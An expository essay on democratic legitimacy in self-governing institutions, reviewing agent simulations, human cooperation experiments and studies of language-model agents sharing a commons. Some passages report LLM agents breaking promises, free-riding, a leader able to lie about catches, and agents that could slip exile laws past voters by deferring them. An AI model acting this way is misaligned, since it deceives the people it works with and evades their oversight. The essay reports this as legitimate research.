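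If the members see every violation, they will revoke, because revoking gives them 1 rather than 0. The representative then gets 0 for a violation and 1 for obedience, so it obeys. If the members notice a violation only with probability *q* and otherwise leave the representative alone, a violation is worth 5(1 − *q*) to it on average, which is more than 1 whenever *q* is below 0.8. The right to dismiss a representative therefore deters violations only if members would catch at least four in five. The researchers also recommend permanent rules for how members pass and repeal other rules, so that a representative can't change that procedure to suit itself.

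In the third group, which Pitt and Mertzani call "MalDemopolis", the members can vote each other out. All the agents dislike tyranny, but they belong to two types with opposed preferences. When the types were equal in number, each won about half the runs. When one type had 51% of the agents, it won 90% of the runs with a quorum of 0.6 and 95% with a quorum of 0.66. Raising the quorum did not protect the smaller type. Pitt and Mertzani recommend keeping questions of citizenship separate from disputes about who gets what, which would protect the minority by definition because nobody could vote it out.

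In a 2018 talk, Pitt said that the experiments show how basic democracy can mitigate oligarchy, autocracy and majority tyranny. "Mitigate" is accurate, because the director kept its office easily. His book *Self-Organising Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) places such systems in a wider theory. An essay that followed it in Technology and Society, *The Principles of Cyber–Anarcho–Socialism* (2022), names five conditions for a working democracy: civic dignity, compatible values, diverse knowledge, accessible education and legitimate consent. Most of these describe the citizens, so a programmer can support them but can't write them as axioms.

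### What the remedies cost

Rotation limits how long anybody can use an office to build up influence. If the 24 houses took turns as head for a week, a hostile head could block a ballot for only seven days. But every head would be a beginner, which could be a problem when a drought requires a quick decision. Rotation also fails if the outgoing head can choose its successor, as the director in SimDemopolis did. A designer should therefore remove the power to assign a second consecutive term, because an assignment that the rules merely forbid still takes effect.

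Selection by lot, which Athens used for most of its offices, prevents anyone from choosing a successor and gives well-connected candidates no advantage. But it also ignores candidates' records. In the 2011 simulation, some agents voted for officers who had complied with the rules, and a lottery would make no use of what those agents knew.

Separating the offices would also have helped on the street, where the head opened ballots, appointed the monitor and heard appeals. Suppose that five of the 24 houses would abuse an office. If one house chosen by lot holds all the power, the chance that it is an abuser is 21%. If three houses chosen by lot hold one office each, the chance that all three are abusers falls to about 0.5%, but the chance that at least one is rises to 52%. A single abuser could still obstruct the other officers, and separation requires more officers and messages. *AgentCity*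 (2026) proposes a separation of powers for an economy of AI agents, including a legislative branch in which agents propose and amend operational rules. It cites a survey in which 68% of 52 designs for groups of language-model agents used dictatorial or simple plurality voting.

None of these arrangements works if members don't know the rules well enough to notice a breach. On the street, somebody would have to compare the reports against reformers with the overdraws that nobody reported. This takes time, and Pitt, Mertzani and Ober include the mental effort of politics among the values a self-governing system has to balance. More safeguards also take more effort. Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, warns that complicated rules can give more power to people with technical expertise, while clear ones invite people to obey the letter and violate the spirit. He writes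 that online organisations built on Aragon, a software system for running a group by code, have often suffered from gaming and hacking.

Groups that make decisions very often may not have time to discuss their rules much. Scott, Mertzani and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations*, using a scenario called Megabike. They note that performance becomes a pressing issue when a system applies its agreed rules frequently and on a large scale. A group could save effort by deliberating about its constitution and following standing rules for daily matters, but it would then depend more on the officers who apply those rules.

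### Online communities with and without a say

Real online communities differ in how many levels of rule-making their members can take part in. Players of the video game Minecraft usually can't go beyond the lowest level. Whoever sets up a server pays for it and, by default, makes every decision about its rules. Frey and Sumner (2018), in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, followed 5,216 of these communities over two years. They recorded the small programs that administrators installed to govern their servers, such as tools for banning players, protecting property or reporting cheats. They counted a server as successful if, for its intended size, it had many players who came back at least once a week for four weeks.

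Large successful servers had more rules, covering a wider range of problems, and relied more on rules that concentrated power in the administrator. Frey and Sumner argue that this pattern, though it resembles Michels's law, has a more practical cause. More players meant more vandalism and more strain on the computer, and somebody had to manage both. If administrators had added rules only to secure their own position, rules should have multiplied as servers grew without making them more successful, but on the larger servers more complex rules went with greater success.

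The study can't show that players are better off without a vote. All the servers started with one ruler, so the study had no comparable group of democracies. It also measured whether players returned, and they may return because their friends are there, even if they dislike the administrator.

Wikipedia's editors can write and revise its policies, so they have access to a level of rule-making that Minecraft players lack. But access doesn't guarantee that control stays widely shared. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, extend the iron law of oligarchy to peer production, the kind of voluntary collaboration that produced Wikipedia. Frey and Sumner also cite research finding that Wikipedia's core rules stayed largely the same while editors built later ones around them. Stable core rules can reflect agreement, or how hard it is for newcomers to change anything.

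Frey and colleagues consider whether competition between communities can replace a say in the rules. Where people can easily start a new community or move to another, an administrator has to satisfy them to keep them. Their three cases cover cryptocurrencies, cannabis data systems and Minecraft. Two involve communities that compete in this way, and competition worked better in one than in the other. A Minecraft player can leave a bad server in a few seconds, but a household that dislikes the head of its electricity pool would have to move or buy its own battery.

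## From participation to legitimacy

A household that can't afford to leave its electricity pool has to live with the pool's decisions, but that doesn't mean it ought to obey them. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to make rules that bind its members, and perceived legitimacy if its members believe it has that right. If the head secretly swaps the totals after a ballot and nobody notices, the members will wrongly believe that the new rule binds them. If the head counts honestly but a false rumour of fraud spreads, the rule may bind members who no longer believe it does.

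The axioms for voting suggest a way to test for normative legitimacy. If rules bind people because those people helped make them, and a program can check who took part, then a program can check whether the rules are legitimate. Whether this test works depends on why taking part should matter, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Where a right to make rules could come from

Members of a society disagree about justice and the common good, and Christiano (2011) argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that each has a fundamental interest in having their judgement respected when they do. He therefore concludes that a society should treat its members as equals in a way they can all see, which he calls public equality. Equal votes do this even for the losers. A household that loses a ballot on rationing may think the result unjust, but it can see that its judgement counted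 as much as its neighbour's.

On this view, a democratic procedure has value in itself only if members also have liberal rights, such as freedom of conscience and expression, and a minimum of economic resources. If a majority knowingly violates the core of the democratic or liberal rights, its decision has no authority and nobody has a duty to obey it. This holds even for a small violation, such as Christiano's example of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. He would let a court strike down such a law if the court reliably catches these violations and leaves other laws alone.

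Fabienne Peter, in *Democratic Legitimacy* (2009), also bases legitimacy on a fair procedure, but gives more weight to the discussion before the vote. For her, members need a fair chance to have others take their knowledge and arguments seriously, but the outcome doesn't have to meet any standard independent of the procedure. The voting procedure that Pitt and colleagues axiomatised in 2012 would do badly by her criteria, because it goes straight from opening a ballot to casting votes, with no step for members to give reasons.

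David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), objects that fairness alone can't explain why people vote, since tossing a coin between the queue and the ration would be fair and much quicker. He concludes that a democratic procedure has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance, and that this claim must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view. A decision can still bind people when it is wrong, much as a jury's verdict does. But expertise alone gives nobody the right to rule, so the neighbours can still question an engineer's authority over the battery even though she may know best how to run it.

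Joseph Raz's account of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), doesn't require participation. He argues that someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. Every house on the street has a reason not to empty the battery, but how much it can safely draw depends on what the other 23 are about to take. The head has that information and the house doesn't, so the house does better by accepting its ration. An unelected head with the same information would have the same authority.

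On Raz's account, authority can vary from person to person. The ration may bind most houses, while a rule about charging temperatures doesn't bind the engineer, who knows more about batteries than the head does. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff uses "authority gaps" for laws that a state makes and enforces but that don't morally bind everyone subject to them. A democracy may have fewer of these gaps if a law's democratic origin can itself create a duty to obey.

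### The argument from participation

Spelled out, the argument for checking legitimacy by program has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules are legitimate if the people they affect share in making them.
2. An institution that follows Ostrom's third principle secures that share.
3. The formal version of the principle lets anyone with a record of events check whether the institution followed it.
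4. Therefore, anyone with the record can check whether the rules are legitimate.

In *Authority Equality and Democracy*, Marmor writes, "Few things become good or desirable only because most people want them." Who ends up in the majority can also be nearly accidental. Sixteen of the 24 houses could outvote the other eight and cut them off after dark. The rule would be legitimate by the first premise, because all 24 houses would have taken part in making it.

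A defender can reply that the premise is about who may settle a disagreement, not whether the settlement is good. The street has to use some sharing rule tonight, and any way of choosing it other than an equal vote gives somebody's judgement extra weight. This reply works when the choice is between the queue and the ration. It doesn't justify the vote to cut off the eight, and Christiano wouldn't want it to, since the eight would fall below an economic minimum. The premise therefore needs a limit. Sharing in the decision on equal terms makes a rule legitimate only if the rule leaves everyone's basic rights and minimum resources intact. Raz would reject even the limited version. He thinks that having voted for a foolish rule gives nobody a reason to follow it, although a vote may help the head discover what the members need.

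The second premise has familiar weaknesses. Ostrom's principle covers only *most* users, and the axioms leave out non-members and let the head decide when to hold a ballot. A designer could fix some of these, for example by letting members call votes.

It is harder to answer the complaint that an equal vote isn't an equal share in making the rules. Residents of the Tanzanian village of Endabeg all belonged to an assembly that decided very little. Defenders of voting can say that members are owed an equal opportunity to influence the result, and that someone who argues well will rightly persuade more people. That is true of persuasion, but the argument is less convincing if a landlord owns nine of the 24 houses and writes the software that votes for all nine.

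The landlord is also a problem for the third premise, because the log would show nine agents casting nine valid votes. The log contains only the events that the institution's rules recognise, so it doesn't show who owns each agent. It may also be wrong, because if the head keeps it, the head can leave out a vote that arrived.

Technical measures can guard against a dishonest record-keeper. Several members can keep copies of the log, and some cryptographic voting systems let each voter confirm that the count included their vote without revealing it to anyone else. The landlord is harder to guard against, because members would need some way outside the log to tie each vote to a household. Company auditors have a similar problem, since accounts can balance and still omit a sale. People audit companies anyway, because audits catch a good deal of fraud.

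Even with all three premises repaired, the conclusion is too strong. If the log shows that house 12 voted and the head left its vote out of the count, then the members did not decide on equal terms. If the log shows no such omission, the claim that they did has passed one test but could still be false for a reason the log doesn't cover. It is therefore much easier to show from a record of events that a rule is illegitimate than that it is legitimate, at least for someone who thinks legitimacy requires a fair vote. For Raz, the ration might still have authority even with house 12's vote left out.

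### Four institutions with perfect logs

In each of the following cases, every member can vote, the head counts correctly and the log is complete.

The company that supplies the street's software offers five allocation methods, all of which first send a tenth of the battery's charge to the company. The members vote among the five freely and as equals, but the company alone chose the tenth, so on Christiano's account their votes give that part of the rule no authority. Raz could accept that part if giving up a tenth is reasonable in exchange for software that leaves the members better off.

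Because the formal axioms run as a program, a member can feed last week's demands through all five methods and see that the company's share is the same under each. The same test would show if a ballot offered two methods with different names but the same allocations, though it can't reveal a method that nobody wrote.

Suppose the street votes 16 to 8 on each of fifty ballots. The losing side may have kept changing, so that a typical house lost about 17 times, or the same eight houses may have lost every time and had no effect on any rule they live under. Because the ballot is private, the records can be identical in both cases. Publishing the votes would reveal a permanent minority but would also expose its members to pressure from their neighbours.

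Each ballot treats the eight as equals, but they could reasonably doubt that the series of ballots as a whole does. They also have little reason to think that voting tends to produce good decisions, as Estlund's account requires. If both sides vote for whatever gives them more electricity, the count measures which side is larger. The street could use the minority's preferred method one week in three, in proportion to the minority's size. This rotation would be easy to check from the log, though somebody would first have to notice the problem, perhaps from the allocations.

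An institution can affect people who aren't its members. Six houses on the street don't belong to the pool. Every evening the pool charges its battery from the grid and overloads the transformer that serves all 30 houses, and the six lose power. The log doesn't record these outages, because an outage in a non-member's house isn't an event under the institution's rules.

Christiano thinks equal votes are inherently just where people have roughly equal stakes. His clearest case is a "common world", in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. He treats a common world as a sufficient condition, so people who share less may still be entitled to an equal say. The six houses have as much at stake as the members in the rule about evening charging, but nothing at stake in whether the members share by queue or by ration. It would make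 sense to give the houses a vote only on charging.

Cindy Holder, a critic of Christiano, suggested that peoples who live in separate common worlds would have no tie that morally compels them to include one another in their decisions. Christiano strongly disagrees. The dispute matters for Ostrom's list because her first principle calls for clear boundaries around the group, which help a resource last but also determine whose objections the group does not have to count.

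Continued membership doesn't show consent when a member can't afford to leave. One family depends on the pool to run a ventilator and has no money for its own battery. It votes against the head's proposals, loses, and stays. The log records continuous membership, as it would for a contented household. David Hume made a similar point in the eighteenth century when he argued that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

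The family's dependence may also affect how it votes, because it has good reason not to annoy a gatekeeper who could exclude it. The street could promise every house two units a day that no ballot or sanction could remove, a small version of Christiano's economic minimum. The family could then oppose the head without risking the ventilator. The street could use a log to prove that the units arrived each day, but not that two were enough.

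### Voting and compliance in people

Experiments are needed to test whether participation makes people *regard* rules as legitimate and obey them. Comparing communities that vote with communities that don't is unreliable, because people who choose a strict rule may be more cooperative to begin with.

DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015), in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, put 160 students into 40 groups and had each group collect tokens from a shared field on a computer screen. Each token was worth two cents. New tokens grew faster near existing ones, and if a group took every token, none grew back in that round. The groups played nine four-minute rounds in three phases.

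The first phase had no rule. Before the second phase, every group got one, such as leaving the tokens alone for the first minute or dividing the field into quarters. Half the groups voted for their rule. The researchers assigned the same set of rules to the other half, so that better rules couldn't explain any difference in results. In half of the voting groups and half of the others, members could also give up one token to take two from someone else. The researchers removed this power for the third phase, so following the rule became entirely voluntary.

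Groups that had both voted and been able to fine each other collected the most, and they continued to do so after the fines ended. Groups with fines and an imposed rule did worst. In the third phase they emptied the field after about 125 of the 240 seconds, compared with about 210 in the other three conditions. Members rarely fined each other (30 times in the groups that voted and 36 times in those that hadn't), so the threat of a fine seems to have mattered more than paying one.

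The surveys help explain the result. On a seven-point scale combining fair procedure and self-determination, voters averaged 4.75 and non-voters 3.71. Yet straight after the vote, both accepted their rule about equally, at 4.85 and 4.79. By the end of the second phase, acceptance had fallen to 4.49 in the groups with votes and fines and to between 3.21 and 3.51 in the others. So people could feel that a procedure was fair without being more willing to accept its result. The difference in acceptance appeared only after they had lived under the rule and seen how others behaved.

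Voting without fines did no better than an imposed rule, mainly because of the members whose choice lost. In 19 of the 20 groups that voted, the winning rule had two of the four votes, so half the group hadn't chosen it. Where nobody could fine them, these members broke the rule and took tokens while the others held back. Where fines were possible, they complied, and their acceptance of the rule seemed to rise slightly, though the increase was not statistically significant. A permanent minority would have far more reason for resentment than these students, who had lost one vote. Hardin's essay on the commons recommended only "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of those affected, though many people remember it as a case for coercion alone. The experiment supports the need for both coercion and agreement.

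The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only ten groups of strangers. The students also couldn't discuss the rules. In *Motivational foundations of communication, voluntary cooperation, and self-governance* (DeCaro, Janssen and Lee, 2021), 41 groups could talk and organise themselves as they liked. Groups that made decisions democratically reported the most trust and the greatest acceptance of their agreements. Shaming and threats backfired in all groups except the democratic ones. Because the groups chose how to govern themselves, trust may have led to democracy rather than the other way round.

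### Is it the vote itself?

A vote can change behaviour by selecting a rule, showing what other people want, and perhaps making people more willing to follow the result. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment to isolate the last effect.

The researchers had 276 students play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds in groups of four, with a different randomly drawn partner from the group each time. Two cooperators earned 50 points each and two defectors 40. A lone defector earned 60 and left the cooperator with 10. Everyone then voted on whether to fine lone defectors 12 points, which would cut their 60 to 48 and make cooperation the best response to a cooperator. The computer randomly either followed the group's vote or ignored it and chose for them, and everyone learned which had happened. This let the researchers compare people who had voted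 the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group had chosen it.

In the next round, these shares of people facing the fine cooperated:

| How the person had voted | The group's vote brought in the fine | The computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

The first row shows a large difference of 24 points, and the second row shows none. In the groups that chose the fine, people who had voted against it later became more cooperative, partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners. As in the token experiment, the people who got what they wanted were the first to benefit from voting.

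Dal Bó and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the original effect to information. When a group chooses the fine, its members learn that others probably favour cooperation, so the researchers ran further sessions with 148 students in which the computer usually imposed the fine, but some people learned that at least two members of their group had voted for it. Among those who had voted for the fine themselves, 62.5% cooperated, well short of 82%.

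Everyone in the table voted, including the people whose votes the computer ignored, so casting a vote wasn't enough to produce the benefit. This is relevant to the street whose five options all pay the software company. However, some of the gap could come from people's annoyance at having a computer discard their votes.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) had 216 students add up two-digit numbers for 20 minutes, for either a flat £8 or a piece rate of 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups of three voted on the payment scheme, and the computer chose for the rest. After the researchers adjusted for who had voted for what, students on the piece rate averaged 44.6 correct answers if their group had chosen it and 41.0 if the computer had, a difference that could easily be chance. The same adjustment showed a clear effect of 13 points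 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. In the arithmetic task, nobody's pay depended on anyone else's work. The researchers suggest that voting may matter mostly where people's best choice depends on what they expect others to do, as it does with a shared resource.

People can also accept rules they didn't help make. DeCaro and colleagues cite a Cuban community that shared a solar power system and obeyed conservation rules it hadn't made, because its mayor was trustworthy and was an electrician. Raz might say the villagers were right to obey. The same review describes an experiment in which people left groups with controlling leaders even when they earned less by leaving. The family with the ventilator can't leave, so its staying is much weaker evidence of what it thinks of the head.

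None of these experiments tests normative legitimacy, since people may willingly follow a rule that nobody had the right to make. Dal Bó and colleagues measured cooperation, not perceived legitimacy, and they note that a group's decision may simply help its members coordinate. If voting makes people more obedient, a head has a motive to stage votes that change nothing.

### Agents that don't mind being overruled

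A program that maximised its own points would have behaved differently from the students. Under the fine, cooperating earns at least as many points as defecting only if the partner cooperates with a probability of at least 30/32, or about 94%. In groups that chose the fine, 72% of members cooperated in the first round. Against a partner drawn from such a group, cooperation earned about 39 points on average and defection about 46. Leaving aside any effect on later rounds, the program would have defected whether it had voted for the fine, voted against it or not voted.

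A designer could write agents that comply more when they have voted. The agents in the queue of legitimate claims already have a number called satisfaction, and the designer could easily add one for fair treatment. A simulation would show what follows if agents respond to voting as people do, but it couldn't show that agents built by strangers in an open network would respond that way.

A vote is still informative among software agents, because an agent can use the result to predict what others will do without feeling anything about it. If 20 of 24 agents vote for the ration, each has better grounds to expect restraint from the rest. But the vote predicts behavior only to the extent that agents act as they voted, and a program can vote for the ration and then ignore it. Fines can also still work, as long as they take away something that the agent's program takes into account. Among agents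 of this kind, monitoring and penalties have to produce the compliance that acceptance produced among the students.

Households can reprogram or disconnect their agents, so their belief in the pool's legitimacy still matters. The students cast their own votes and learned at once whether those votes had decided the matter, whereas a household whose software votes for it every few seconds may not know that a vote took place. These experiments don't show whether voting by proxy makes owners more willing to accept the result. There is some reason to doubt it, since even the students' own votes had no such effect when the computer ignored them.

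The normative accounts also apply first to the agents' owners. Christiano bases the right to an equal say on people's interest in having their judgements respected. An agent with no interests has no such claim, so if excluding it from a ballot wrongs anyone, it wrongs the household that owns it. This is a reason to count votes by household instead of by agent, so that a household running three agents still has one vote. If some agents had interests of their own, the case for including them would have to be based on those interests, and the voting log would contain no evidence of them.

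### What a log can and cannot establish

If the log is complete and nobody has altered it, a member or an outside auditor can use it to establish:

- which agents had the power to vote in each ballot, and which of them used it;
- whether the declared winner follows from the recorded votes and the counting method in force;
- who opened each ballot, and how long members went without one;
- whether the head's allocations and sanctions matched the rules at the time;
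- whether the head ruled on every appeal before an exclusion took effect, provided that the rules require it to record refusals as well as successes;
- whether the options on a ballot would have produced different allocations from the same demands.

The log alone cannot establish:

- whether the ballot left out an option that members would have preferred;
- whether the same members lose every time, if the ballot is secret;
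- whether one owner controls several of the voters;
- whether the monitor's readings were true, or the head considered an appeal before refusing it;
- what the rules cost people outside the institution;
- whether members stay because they are content or because they can't afford to leave;
- whether voters understood the choice, which affects how they vote: Dal Bó, reviewing experiments on democratic institutions, reports one in which support for an efficient rule seemed to depend on it;
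- whether the people who live under the rules believe that anyone had the right to make them.

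## Experiments with language-model agents that share a resource

Agents that cheated in Pitt's simulations could reform after a suspension only because the programmers had made that possible, so the simulations couldn't test whether penalties improve behaviour. More recent experiments use language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An agent built on one reads the rules and the state of the resource in English and writes what it will do, so experimenters can observe how it reacts to a fine or a vote without programming the reaction in advance.

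The rules can also become vaguer. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts language-model agents, whose norms lie in their instructions and training, with older agent systems, whose designers could sometimes prove from explicit rules that a resource would never run out. An explicit rule can set house 12's limit at 15 units, but an agent told to take a fair share has to decide what is fair. It can misread the rule, argue with its neighbours about it or find a case the rule doesn't cover.

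Language-model agents can also make promises and break them. In the contribution game of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Qwen agents made 143 explicit promises, such as to put in 15 tokens, and broke 13.3% of them. Without a manager or any communication, groups of Qwen agents never cooperated and groups of Claude agents always did, so results from one model may not apply to another.

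### Talk without rules

Several later experiments extend GovSim, a simulated commons that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, the program publishes every catch, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. A full lake can therefore support a total catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. The researchers also wrote versions about a pasture and a polluted river with the same arithmetic. They tested 15 models, running each version five times.

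The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of its runs. Claude-3 Opus did so in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Eight models never did, and their resource usually collapsed within two months.

The designers imposed two of Ostrom's principles, a fixed membership and free, perfect monitoring. There were no penalties or votes, so any limit the agents agreed on was voluntary. To isolate the effect of talking, the researchers ran the four most successful models without conversations, and overuse rose by 22%. Ostrom reported a similar benefit from communication among people.

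Talk was less effective against an agent that didn't share the group's aims. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a pattern, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less, but they couldn't fine or exclude it when persuasion failed.

In another test, Piatti and colleagues added a statement to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups survived four months longer on average. The researchers attribute this to moral reasoning of the form "what if everybody did that?" But the statement also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many models had trouble working out, so knowing the limit may have helped as much as the moral reasoning.

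### Choosing to live under sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public good game to let agents choose whether to accept sanctions, which GovSim did not have. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents had 20 tokens each and chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. They then decided how much to contribute to their group's pool, which grew by 60% before its members shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, members could spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave its target one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

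The researchers compared the models with people who had played a similar game in an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues:

| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Joined the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
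| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low setting | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models in the last three rows, which work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed least. Agents using o1-mini often explained that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff, which is correct for a single round without sanctions.

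All the models used rewards more than punishment, unlike the people. This was partly sensible, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four. In a single run, agents using o3-mini on its highest setting contributed 12.6 tokens on average but earned only about 37 per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Like the honest group ruined by its own monitor in the 2012 simulation, they spent more on enforcement than they gained from it.

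The possibility of penalties matches part of Ostrom's fifth principle, though the penalties did not have to be graduated. Each agent chose whether to join the group with penalties but had no say in how they worked. The main experiment also can't show that sanctions caused the cooperation, because cooperative agents may have preferred the group that had them.

Two other studies compare the same game with and without punishment. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage did not increase cooperation at any model size. Agents punished in one round were no more likely to punish others in the next, so retaliation doesn't explain the failure. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), costly punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, although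 it raises them in human groups. Contributions fell most in the models that punished most. They stayed level in only two models, neither of which ever punished.

This is discouraging for a designer who hopes that copying Ostrom's fifth principle will reform cheats. However, peer punishment differs from a penalty imposed by an official, and neither study tested a penalty that grows with an agent's record of violations.

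### Electing a leader or voting on a norm

Elections are another way for a group to exercise some control without writing rules. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added them to GovSim. In each group of eight agents, four were candidates, with instructions ranging from self-sacrificing to ruthlessly competitive. Each candidate wrote an agenda, and the other four agents elected a leader by plurality. The leader's agenda guided the discussion but was not binding. Only the leader saw the true catches, which it reported to the others, so it could lie about them.

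Across three models, groups with elected leaders survived more than twice as long as groups without a leader. They also survived 35% longer than groups with a permanent leader, but that average hides a large difference between good and bad leaders. These are the results for GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful:

| Leadership | Cycles survived (out of 6) | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 118 |
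| Elected | 4.5 | 179 |
| Permanent, favours the group | 5.8 | 221 |
| Permanent, competitive | 1.1 | 101 |

Elections mainly protected the group against a bad leader, since competitive candidates often got no votes. A good appointed leader did better than elections, but the comparison is slightly unfair because losing candidates kept fishing in the lake, and the competitive ones took large catches. The designers imposed the elections, which gave members a limited version of Ostrom's third principle because they could choose who proposed a policy but couldn't make a rule.

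*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which agents share a fishery. Each agent decides how hard to fish, can pay to punish another, and sees how well some of the others are doing. Every round, each agent proposes a norm in plain English, and the group votes on the proposals. The program announces the winning norm, but the agents judge for themselves who has broken it.

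The researchers then removed the vote, the information about other agents' success, or both. Runs could last up to 50 rounds and ended early if the stock collapsed or an agent starved. Groups with neither the vote nor the information lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups with only the information lasted just 17.6, perhaps because agents copied whoever had just overfished. Groups with only the vote lasted 27.1, but this varied by model. GPT-4o groups averaged 16.7 rounds, while groups using the other two models averaged 32.3.

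This is the clearest evidence in these experiments for Ostrom's third principle, although the researchers imposed the voting procedure and the agents chose only the norm. But removing the vote also removed the shared norm, so the benefit could come from having any norm at all rather than from voting on it. Dal Bó and colleagues separated these two effects in people. Researchers could do the same with language models by announcing one group's winning norm to another group that hadn't voted on it.

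Norms could also do harm by making agents too restrained. In a well-stocked fishery, some groups with altruistic starting instructions, such as preserving the lake for future generations, caught so little that members starved.

### Rules without enforcement

Niranjani and colleagues used a public good game to compare constitutions that agents wrote themselves with an imposed one found by an outside search. Six agents could propose amendments every ten rounds and adopt them by majority vote. Groups without a constitution scored 0.336 on a combined measure of productivity, survival and harm, groups that wrote their own scored 0.376, and groups with the imposed one scored 0.472.

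The imposed constitution told agents to contribute all ten tokens and to pay to punish anyone who gave less. None of the 30 groups that deliberated, in this game or the two others, proposed costly punishment. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to punish its own members. That may be too strong, because one rule they quote from these groups is a 5% penalty for contributing too little. The groups accepted penalties but relied on members to comply voluntarily. The outside search also had 30 rounds of trial and error to find a better rule, while the groups met only a few times.

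The ranking reversed when the researchers changed the game so that each token in the pool shrank to three-quarters of its value. Contributing now made everyone poorer, but the imposed constitution still required it. Its score stayed at about 0.477, while groups without a constitution reached 0.513 and groups that wrote their own rules reached 0.536. Ostrom's second principle, that rules should fit local conditions, may explain this better than her third, that the people affected by rules should help change them. The deliberating agents could see the new conditions, but the outside search was run without that information, so an outsider who repeated the search might have matched their score.

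### Laws that agents write as code

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents write their laws in Python, so a program can carry out penalties without volunteers. Five agents share a lake like GovSim's for 12 rounds, but each needs seven fish per round and drops out permanently if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings. After fishing, agents may propose laws that limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between members or exile someone. The program tests each law on a copy of the lake, returns faulty ones for repair, and then shows voters a preview of the effects. A law that wins a majority runs in every later round.

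Agents in this experiment could therefore add a rule that no designer wrote, which the members of Pitt's institutions couldn't do. The designer still fixed the voting method and the list of things a law could change. In the control groups, agents could talk but not pass laws. Rehm ran eight models five times each in three lakes, two of which shrank during the game. A run counted as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved.

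| Final size of the lake | Most it can yield per round | Five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-government seems to have helped where there was enough for everyone, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. In the smallest lake, laws made almost no difference. The 2.5% there comes from a single run, in which the members passed a law exiling four of the five, including the member who wrote it. The run counts as a success because exile was not counted as starvation, though few people would say that the institution had lasted.

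The agents in the smallest lake often proposed exile but voted it down. Across all three lakes, agents passed 35% of proposed catch limits and 23% of welfare laws, but only 1.6% of the laws whose preview named someone to be exiled. Rehm treats the vote as the bottleneck. The voters had some reason for caution, though. A yield of 28 fish feeds four agents, yet 91 of the 118 exile laws that named victims in the smallest lake would have removed at least two members at once.

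Three other changes to the experiment may have helped groups on the smallest lake. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, success rose to 15%, though the difference from majority rule could be due to chance. Extended reasoning raised it to 27.5%, and every successful group had reduced its membership. A treasury of 100 units, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law, also raised success to 27.5%, but ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members.

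A preview based on the present state of the lake also misses penalties that take effect later. If a law exiles a member once the stock falls below some level, the preview shows no exile until that happens. Rehm took one such law from an earlier run and put slightly different versions of it to a vote. Agents approved the exile 8% of the time when it was immediate and the preview named the victim, and 55% when it was deferred. Two-thirds of voters mentioned the removal when they explained their votes on the deferred law, so most hadn't misread it. Showing them the full code lowered approval of both versions but left a wide gap between the two. Rehm doesn't claim that the agents who wrote the laws deferred exiles to get them passed, but an agent could use deferral to get around the voters.

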